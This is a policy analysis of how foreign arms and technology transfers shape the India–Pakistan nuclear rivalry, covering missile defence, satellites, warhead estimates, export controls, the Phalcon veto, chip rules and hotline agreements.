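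The results depend heavily on k. The table shows how much each state's level changes after the same transfer of 3, with the other values unchanged.

| Strength of reaction (k) | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +3.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +15.8 | +14.2 | +12.8 |
| −0.3 | +3.3 | −1.0 | +0.3 |

If k is as large as a, the race continues without limit. In the last row k is negative, so a state disarms a little when its rival arms. Similarly, Oren (1994), in *The Indo-Pakistani Arms Competition*, found that when one of the two countries had a high level of armament, the other tended to have a low one. His data predate both countries' 1998 nuclear tests, so the pattern may not have lasted.

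The model reduces each state's forces to one number, so a warning radar counts the same as a missile that can destroy a launcher. It has no delays, although a satellite programme takes years. It gives both states the same k and a, although India's defence budget is about nine times Pakistan's. It assumes that a transfer adds to what the recipient would have built anyway, whereas a government might use free help to save money. It also does not predict whether any state goes to war.

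### Interceptors, the Ababeel and Chinese optics

The clearest South Asian case of one programme answering another is missile defence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | India intercepts a ballistic missile in a test for the first time |
| January 2017 | Pakistan tests the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads |
| March 2018 | China discloses that it has sold Pakistan optics for tracking missile tests |
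| 2018 | India orders the Russian S-400 |
| October 2023 | Pakistan tests the Ababeel again |
| March 2024 | India tests the Agni-V with several warheads |
| August 2025 | Unconfirmed reports of a failed Ababeel test |

After the 2017 test, Pakistan's government said the Ababeel was meant to keep the country's missiles effective as missile defences spread in the region. The order of events fits that explanation, and Kristensen and colleagues accept it. In the earlier example of a defence with 20 interceptors, putting three warheads instead of one on each of five missiles would cut the chance of stopping every warhead from 99 to 9 percent.

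Israel contributed to India's tracking radar, and China contributed to Pakistan's flight tests. A Chinese team spent three months in Pakistan assembling and calibrating the tracking optics and training staff, according to CSIS's *China Reports Sale Of Advanced Missile Technology To Pakistan*. "We simply gave them a pair of eyes," a Chinese researcher said, as quoted in The Quint's *Pakistan Gets Powerful Missile Tracking System From China*. Such optics are especially useful for testing a missile with several warheads, because engineers need to see exactly when and how each one separates.

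Pakistan first tested the Ababeel missile 14 months before China disclosed the sale, so the sale cannot have prompted the missile's development if the equipment arrived shortly before the disclosure. The sale could have sped up later work, but there is little sign that it did. The next known test came five and a half years after the disclosure. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace-research institute SIPRI, think it unlikely that Pakistan had deployed the missile by January 2026.

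Pakistan could counter Indian interceptors by putting several warheads on each missile, but this could make Indian drones and satellites more dangerous to its arsenal unless it also built more launchers. Suppose Pakistan has 12 warheads and India has a 70 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. With one warhead per launcher, India has a 1.4 percent chance of destroying all 12. With three warheads on each of four launchers, the chance rises to 24 percent.

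India's Agni-V adds to the pressure on Pakistan because Pakistani planners cannot be sure where India would aim the extra warheads. The missile's range of more than 5,000 kilometres is meant for reaching Chinese cities, and India's much shorter-range missiles already cover Pakistan.

### Satellites ordered before the supposed provocation

The dates fit an arms race less well in the case of Pakistan's Chinese-launched satellites and India's plan for 52 surveillance satellites. India's cabinet approved the plan in 2024, before the first of Pakistan's six recent launches, in January 2025. At least three of those launches came under an agreement Pakistan made with China in 2022, before India's decision. Neither government was responding to satellites the other had just launched, though each may have known what the other was planning.

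The size of India's plan also suggests that India has China in mind. India would need far fewer than 52 satellites to stay ahead of Pakistan, which has only a handful, but China reportedly has more than 510 reconnaissance satellites, about ten times as many as India plans. Even so, the Indian satellites will also pass over Pakistan.

Pakistan's agreement with PIESAT for 20 satellites, which came after India's plan, is a better candidate for a response. But it also came four months after the fighting of May 2025, which was reason enough to want more satellites. South Asian Voices cites Chinese-Pakistani cooperation in space as a reason for India to launch its 52 satellites sooner. It describes the plan as a ten-year programme, although CENJOWS gives 2029 as the completion date. If India does speed up, that will be stronger evidence of a race than its original decision was.

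### Rockets and shields after May 2025

Pakistan announced a new Army Rocket Force Command during its independence celebrations of 13–14 August 2025. Narendra Modi announced India's planned shield, Mission Sudarshan Chakra, on 15 August, India's independence day. The announcements were too close together for either plan to have been a response to the other. Both governments were reacting to the May fighting, in which Pakistan had too few conventional missiles to match India's strikes on Pakistani air bases, and India faced waves of drones and missiles.

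Pakistan's new command will operate the Fatah family of conventional rockets and missiles, which have ranges from 140 to about 750 kilometres. India is developing its own rocket force for use against both Pakistan and China. Pakistan's missiles could reach Indian air bases and radars that have nuclear roles.

India's missile defence and Pakistan's missile force will now drive each other's growth. If India's defence stops 80 percent of incoming missiles, Pakistan has to fire 50 to land ten. If India improves the figure to 90 percent, Pakistan has to fire 100. Each improvement therefore gives Pakistan a reason to build many more missiles, which in turn gives India a reason to buy more interceptors. China could sell Pakistan guidance and targeting data, and Russia could sell India more air-defence systems.

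Money limits how far Pakistan can compete with India. In June 2025, a month after the fighting, Pakistan's government raised the defence budget by 20 percent while cutting total spending. The increase was worth roughly $1.5 billion, part of which was absorbed by inflation, and brought the defence budget to about $9 billion. India planned to spend about $81 billion in the same year, so it could match Pakistan's increase by raising its own budget less than 2 percent. Pakistan could not pay for a network of satellites and sensors equivalent to China's on its own, which is one reason transfers from China matter so much to it.

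### What the warhead numbers show

| State | January 2025 | January 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 600 | 620 | Growth expected over the coming decade |
| India | 180 | 190 | More warheads probably in production |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Growth likely, but forecasts vary widely |

These are SIPRI's estimates. The 2026 figures come from Kristensen and Korda, and India's 2025 figure comes from The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). None of the three governments publishes its total, so the estimates rest on what analysts can learn about launchers and stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium.

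Estimates of India's arsenal show little sign that it grew faster after China expanded its help to Pakistan, as it should have if foreign transfers drove the number of warheads.

| Year | India's estimated warheads | Average yearly rise since the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 80–100 | |
| 2018 | 130–140 | 7–8 |
| 2024 | 172 | 6 |
| 2026 | 190 | 9 |

The first figure is from Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, and the 2024 figure is from the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Growth was slowest between 2018 and 2024, although Pakistan reportedly had access to China's restricted navigation signal by the end of 2018. The faster rise since 2024 is hard to interpret because the total of 190 includes 30 warheads for missiles still in production, according to Telangana Today's *India’s nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). The same researchers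 work on both the American and Swedish estimates, so the two are not independent checks on each other.

Pakistan's estimated warhead total has stayed at 170 since 2023. In that time India deployed S-400 batteries, tested a missile with several warheads and bombed Pakistani air bases. Kristensen and colleagues think Pakistan adds about five to ten warheads a year on average, which should have added 10 to 20 between their 2023 and 2025 estimates. Either production has slowed or their method is too coarse to detect a change of that size. In both cases, the estimates would not show a small response to a particular transfer.

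Warhead numbers are also unlikely to show a quick response. Pakistan completed three of its four plutonium reactors during the past 15 years, so its plutonium output today reflects decisions it made long before the recent transfers. Governments can change how they deploy existing warheads much faster. SIPRI thinks that India may now keep 12 warheads deployed, apparently on a single missile submarine, and that China may have up to 34 with its operational forces. SIPRI's earlier estimates listed no deployed warheads for India.

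Kristensen and colleagues expect Pakistan's arsenal to reach about 200 warheads by the late 2020s if it keeps growing at its present rate. They think it may then level off unless India greatly expands its arsenal or its conventional forces. This is an action-reaction forecast, but it covers India's whole military buildup, of which foreign help is only a part.

### Other reasons to build

*Understanding the Arms "Race" in South Asia* (Dalton and Tandler, 2012) argued that India and Pakistan compete over security but are not in an arms race, because they are pursuing very different goals. India's choice of missiles supports this view. Over the past decade it has put more resources into long-range weapons that appear to be meant for China, although the rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences its plans. After the 2020 border clashes with China, India also turned part of its army's offensive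 force from the Pakistani border towards the Chinese one.

Richardson's equations can represent this if the two states react with different strength. Suppose Pakistan still reacts to India with k = 0.5 but India reacts to Pakistan with k = 0.1. A transfer of 3 to India then raises Pakistan's level by 1.6, while the same transfer to Pakistan raises India's by 0.3. American transfers to India would lead Pakistan to arm, but India would react little to Pakistan's buildup. Unequal reactions fit the evidence better than equal ones, at least before May 2025. The fighting that month may have made India more sensitive to what China gives Pakistan.

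A different explanation is that laboratories and factories with a missile programme want to continue it, whatever the neighbours do. Kristensen and Korda list corporate lobbying and media hype among the causes of nuclear modernisation worldwide, along with ageing equipment and the lack of arms-control treaties, but they think the most important cause may be each state's wish to protect its ability to retaliate. India's arsenal has grown fairly steadily, as one would expect if production lines ran at a constant pace. Industrial momentum is a weaker explanation for Pakistan's choice of a missile with several warheads, a difficult design that it has tested successfully only a few times.

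Domestic politics probably affected Pakistan's June 2025 budget. *External and Domestic Drivers of Nuclear Trilemma in Southern Asia* (Yuan, 2023) lists nationalism, public opinion and civil-military relations as influences on nuclear risk in the region. Pakistan's army had just claimed a victory and was unusually popular, so the government could raise the defence budget with little opposition even as it cut other spending. But the army also had aircraft, radars and runways to repair, and either the politics or the repairs alone would have led to an increase.

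Prestige explains when India and Pakistan announce their plans better than it explains what they buy. Both governments announced plans during independence celebrations in 2025, and Modi named India's after the discus of a Hindu god. Pakistan displayed the Ababeel missile in its national day parade in March 2024, while it was still in development. Displaying the missile would have been enough if Pakistan had wanted only prestige.

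Transfers have probably influenced the kinds of weapons that India and Pakistan build more than the number of warheads. Pakistan's Ababeel missile is the best example, because Pakistan said it developed the missile to counter missile defences, and the timing fits. India's satellites and long-range missiles are more simply explained by China's own power, and India would probably have wanted them even if China had never supplied Pakistan.

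### Do arms transfers lead to war?

Statistical studies have examined this question for the Cold War, when the United States armed Pakistan and the Soviet Union armed India. *Cold War Imperatives and Quarrelsome Clients* (Sanjian 1998) found that the two superpowers were indifferent to how their supplies affected relations between India and Pakistan. *Nested rivalries* (Kinsella 1995) examined four regions, including South Asia, from 1950 to 1990 and found that superpower competition, arms transfers and regional rivalry were closely connected.

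A transfer might affect a recipient in two opposite ways. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, proposed that weapons shipments make a government more confrontational, while dependence on the supplier restrains it because the government fears being cut off in a crisis. *Dangerous weapons*, a University of Missouri dissertation, found that arms imports make a state more likely to start a militarised dispute. Alliances made no significant difference once the study took imports into account.

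*International Arms Transfer and Interstate Conflicts*, a paper posted on a personal web page, combined SIPRI's records of arms transfers with a data set of disputed territories. Its result was more reassuring: arming a state whose territory another state claims makes a militarised dispute less likely. The two findings are compatible if weapons embolden states that want to change the status quo but protect states that do not. That distinction gives little guidance on Kashmir, where India and Pakistan each claim land that the other holds.

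The largest data set, in Benmelech and Monteiro's *Military Spending and War* (2025), covers military spending in 161 countries over 75 years. They found no increase in conflict in the first few years after a country raised its spending. A 12 percent rise, the size of a typical yearly change, was associated with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. This effect is small, since it would lower the share of years in which countries were in some conflict from 26 percent to about 25.5 percent.

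Most of those conflicts were civil wars. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at pairs of states, they found no significant effect of joint spending on direct conflict between the two. They found an effect only when they included indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies. An 11 percent rise in joint spending was then associated with a 5.3 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. But this part of the study covered only 61 conflicts. Spending is also an imperfect measure of transfers, because a free data feed from a partner never appears in the recipient's budget.

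Studies linking arms imports to war all have trouble separating cause from effect. Governments buy weapons when they expect a war, so imports may rise before fighting without causing it. Records of arms sales also mainly cover large conventional equipment, such as aircraft, missiles and radars, and omit navigation signals, shared intelligence and most software.

Even with better records, the small number of nuclear rivals would make it hard to measure how transfers affect the risk of war. Suppose a certain kind of transfer raised the yearly chance of war between two nuclear-armed states from 2 to 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 3,800 annual observations with the transfer and as many without it, counting one per pair of states each year. India and Pakistan have provided 28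 since their nuclear tests of 1998.

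## Export controls, vetoes and agreements

Governments have tried to stop transfers that could destabilize a nuclear rivalry, or to limit the harm from those that go ahead. Export-control regimes restrict sales of missiles and military technology. A powerful ally can also block a particular deal, and rivals can agree to warn each other of missile launches. Most of these tools date from before partners began supplying live images and AI.

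### The missile and technology regimes

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987 as an understanding among seven industrial countries and now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover rockets, cruise missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and their main parts, including guidance sets. Under the regime, members should license these exports only rarely, whatever their purpose, and must never export factories for making them. Members have more freedom to export less sensitive parts and other missiles that can fly at least 300 kilometres.

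The range limit leaves some dangerous weapons off the control list. Pakistan's short-range Nasr falls well below the limit, so the list does not cover it as a complete missile. Members are still supposed to control any export that may be intended for delivering nuclear weapons. The limit also affects how states describe their missiles. India and Russia gave the BrahMos a stated range of 290 kilometres, and India tested longer-range versions after it joined the regime in 2016.

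The Wassenaar Arrangement, which started work in 1996, has 42 members. Its much broader list covers military equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as sensors, navigation equipment and computers.

| State | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia | Members | Members |
| India | Member since 2016 | Member since 2017 |
| China | Not a member, but has agreed to apply the guidelines | Not a member |
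| Israel | Not a member, but follows the guidelines informally | Not a member |
| Pakistan, North Korea | Not members | Not members |

The entries on Chinese and Israeli adherence come from NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, which also lists China's application to join as still under review. China, Pakistan's main supplier, is therefore outside both regimes.

Neither regime is a treaty or has inspectors. Each government applies the lists through its own laws and decides whether to approve a sale. An MTCR member considering a sale that another member has refused must consult that member first. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires members to report arms transfers to non-members every six months. Russia does not have to report its S-400 sales to India under this rule, because India is a member. The rule covers arms such as aircraft and missiles, but not radars or satellites.

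Both regimes take decisions by consensus, so one member can block a change. SIPRI (2022) found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow MTCR member, had made agreement in that regime even harder. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list in 2025. Members did agree that year to update the entries on imaging sensors and cameras (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). Some governments have stopped waiting for consensus. In November 2026, the European Union added further data-centre chip controls that the regimes had not jointly agreed (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026).

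Export controls work best when a government wants to stop one of its companies from selling something. They do little when the government itself wants the transfer, as China presumably does when it helps Pakistan.

### Signals, images and hosted software

A customs officer could stop a missile's navigation receiver from entering Pakistan, but not the signal it uses, which a satellite broadcasts over the whole region. Similarly, a licence may cover a satellite's camera but not the pictures it takes.

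| Capability | What the regimes can usually reach | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted navigation signal | Receivers and guidance sets for missiles | The broadcast itself |
| Satellite images | Satellites, cameras and imaging sensors | Pictures sent to the recipient |
| AI for finding launchers | Listed chips; listed software that the recipient downloads | Answers from a model on the supplier's servers |
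| Satellite launches | Rockets and rocket technology sent abroad | A launch from the supplier's own territory |

SIPRI notes that all the main export control regimes require controls on intangible transfers of technology, so emailing the design of a missile part can need a licence, just as sending it by post would. National laws can go further. American law, for example, treats helping a foreign military to use certain weapons as a service that needs approval.

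Governments disagree about how export controls apply to hosted software, which customers use over the internet without downloading it. A SIPRI study of surveillance programs found that some states were unsure whether giving access counts as an export. German guidance takes account of where the server is, while Britain and the Netherlands look at where the user is. The United States has said that access is not in itself an export if the provider uses strong enough encryption, with exceptions for some users and countries. The same uncertainty would apply if a model on a server in China searched images of India for launchers and sent Pakistan only the coordinates.

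Space programmes have more explicit protection, as the MTCR states that it does not aim to impede them unless they could contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. When China launches a Pakistani imaging satellite on a Chinese rocket, Pakistan gains no missile technology from the launch, but the satellite can photograph Indian missile bases.

### The Phalcon radar

The United States stopped Israel from selling China the Phalcon, a surveillance radar carried on a large aircraft. Neither regime had prevented the sale, which Israel and China began discussing in 1994–95. According to the Middle East Institute New Delhi, Israel kept Washington informed, and the Clinton administration raised no objection for several years, though it did not fully approve.

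The administration made its opposition public in late 1999, when the first Russian-supplied aircraft arrived in Israel to be fitted with the radar. American officials argued that the Phalcon could shift the military balance in the Taiwan Strait in China's favour (Arms Control Association, *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal*). They could not use American law to stop the sale, because the State Department had no reason to believe that the radar contained US-controlled technology (Arms Control Association, *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal*, 1999). But Israel received more American aid than any other country, and on 12 July 2000 it announced that it would halt the deal for four radars, worth about $1 billion.

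China protested that no other country had the right to interfere in its relations, according to Al Bawaba's *China Angry at US Interference over Phalcon Deal* (2000). A year later, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon told China's president in a letter that Israel would not reconsider, and Israel prepared to negotiate compensation (Arms Control Association, 2001).

In March 2004 Israel signed a $1.1 billion contract to supply three Phalcon aircraft to India, again using Russian-made planes. Washington had earlier urged a delay because it feared provoking Pakistan, but this time it tacitly approved the sale, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel, India Sign Major Arms Deal*. Israel delivered the aircraft in 2009 and 2011, and Al-Monitor (2020) reported that India was about to approve a second purchase.

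The airborne Phalcon radar matters to Pakistan's deterrent because some of Pakistan's nuclear-capable missiles fly low. Because of the Earth's curve, a ground radar 20 metres up can detect a cruise missile flying at 50 metres from only about 48 kilometres away. At 850 km/h, the missile covers that distance in less than three and a half minutes. The Phalcon's reported range of about 400 kilometres would give 28 minutes, and Indian fighters would then have a much better chance of intercepting a Babur cruise missile or a nuclear-armed Mirage. The aircraft that carry the radar also protect India against conventional attack. Three of them could not watch two borders continuously for long.

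Washington vetoed a radar sale that might have helped China fight American forces near Taiwan, but asked for a delay when the radar threatened only Pakistan's forces. The veto therefore seems to have protected the United States, the supplier's ally, more than stability in general. Timing partly justifies Washington's approach, because India and Pakistan were close to war in 2002 but had agreed a ceasefire in Kashmir and begun talks by March 2004. American officials could reasonably have thought the sale less provocative by then.

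The veto also only delayed China, which developed its own airborne radars and later sold some to Pakistan. Pakistan bought others from Sweden. When a veto blocks a sale, the supplier loses a customer, which may then build its own systems and compete with the supplier.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

The newest American export control tries to restrict a service, the rental of computing time on AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. Much of this trade went through data centres in South-East Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls on such goods, issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using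 foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

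The rule also applies to chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that centres already providing significant computing power to these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned companies.

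The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

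If the rule survives, it could slow the development of large Chinese models, including any that the Chinese armed forces later adapt. The licence requirement depends on where a company is based, so American officials do not have to prove a military purpose. In May 2025 BIS had also warned that foreign companies could face sanctions for training models for Chinese firms if those models could support military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

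The rule can do very little about AI that China passes to Pakistan. It restricts access to chips but does not restrict where a finished model goes. China can train a model on chips it already has or makes itself, then give Pakistan a copy or run it on Chinese servers. The rule also abolished an earlier American control on the export of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though that control would not have bound the Chinese government.

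A program that finds launchers also needs far less computing power than a large language model. Suppose that training one takes 10²¹ calculations, which is a generous allowance for an image detector, and that each of 750 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The training would take

10²¹ / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3,300 seconds

or less than an hour. A Chinese company could do this without exceeding the threshold. Pakistani companies are outside the remote-access control altogether, because Pakistan is not under an American arms embargo, although shipping the chips to Pakistan still requires a licence.

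### Launch data, test notices and hotlines

States cannot stop most transfers to a rival, so they may do better to reduce the chance that someone misreads a transfer. Several agreements are meant to do this.

| Agreement | Terms | Carried out? | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian centre for launch data, June 2000 | Officers of both states share warning data on missile and space launches | Never opened | A harmless launch looks like an attack |
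| India–Pakistan missile-test agreement, October 2005 | At least three days' notice before a five-day test period; flights stay at least 40 km from the border | Generally | A test looks like an attack |
| India–Pakistan military hotline, since 1971 | Direct line between the directors of military operations | In regular use | Each side misreads the other's moves, or cannot arrange a ceasefire |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Outsiders cannot check | A machine launches nuclear weapons |
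| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Humans always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to an American minister | No published text | AI escalates a conflict without supervision |

The American and Russian governments had good reason to want a shared centre. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had given advance notice of the launch, but it had not reached the crews. Around New Year 2000, when officials feared computer failures, Russian and American officers in Colorado monitored American warning data together.

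Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2000 to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, where each side was to report the time and place of a launch, the type of missile and its expected impact area. The project stalled over taxes and legal liability, and later over worsening relations, including disputes about missile defence.

Even a working centre would have had trouble reassuring one partner that the other was not attacking. Suppose an alarm leads Russian leaders to put the chance of an American attack at 50 percent, and an American officer then tells them that the rocket is harmless. If the officer would say this 99 percent of the time when it was true and 90 percent of the time during a real attack, the reassurance lowers the probability of an attack only to 48 percent under Bayes' rule. If the reassurance comes with data that an attacker could fake only 10 percent of the time,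 the probability falls to 9 percent. Such a centre is most useful for launches by a third country, when neither partner has a reason to lie.

The India–Pakistan missile test agreement is modest but has lasted through years of very bad relations. It covers only ballistic missiles, so neither country has to announce tests of cruise missiles such as the Babur or the BrahMos. Even a requirement to announce cruise missile tests could not have prevented India's accidental launch in March 2022, but a quick call could have explained it. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

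A missile fired from Islamabad would reach Delhi in six and a half minutes, leaving officials little time to explain it over a hotline before it landed, though a call might still prevent retaliation. The military hotline was more useful in ending the fighting of May 2025. According to India's foreign secretary, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the afternoon of 10 May, and they agreed to stop firing that evening. Pakistan had also reportedly asked India, in talks between the two directors, to pull back a weapon.

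### Pledges of human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement set no limits on AI in warning systems or targeting and no way to check compliance. Leaders could therefore honour it while relying on an AI assessment they had no time to question.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader still and does not mention the armed forces. If Bessent described the talks correctly, the agreement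 covers far more decisions than the Lima pledge, but there is no published text to hold either government to.

Neither pledge binds India or Pakistan, and neither restricts what China or the United States may give them. A supplier could apply the principle to its transfers, for instance by delivering targeting software that shows the original image and requires an officer to approve each target. A recipient with its own copy of the software might be able to remove that step later.

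### Helping a rival's deterrent to work

Some transfers, such as reliable warning and secure communications, could make everyone safer, including the supplier's enemies. American officials accepted part of this argument in 1999, when they offered to help Russia finish a large warning radar in Siberia if it accepted changes to the treaty limiting missile defences. Russia refused. The United States was interested in coded locks for Pakistan's weapons for similar reasons.

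Critics object that any system that makes a nuclear force safer to operate also makes it easier to use. China's move towards launch on warning is one example. A government that trusts its controls may also keep more weapons assembled and ready.

Whether this objection holds depends on how much the recipient changes its behaviour. Suppose better controls cut the daily chance of an unauthorised launch from an assembled weapon by 90 percent. If the recipient used to keep its weapons assembled for 10 days a year and now does so for 50, the yearly risk still falls by half. If it now does so for 200 days, the risk doubles, because the number of days rises twentyfold while the daily risk falls only tenfold.

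A supplier could make its help conditional on the recipient keeping warheads apart from missiles. This condition would be easier to enforce with a data feed, which the supplier can cut off, than with know-how. But a feed that might stop in a crisis gives the recipient another reason to act early. The most useful transfers are therefore probably those that work without the supplier and do not speed up an attack, such as buried cables, protected shelters and training in how to recognise false alarms.

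The objection to better warning is weaker for India and Pakistan than for China, because missile flight times between their capitals are too short for leaders to launch on warning. It would be stronger if either government let a machine decide whether to launch.
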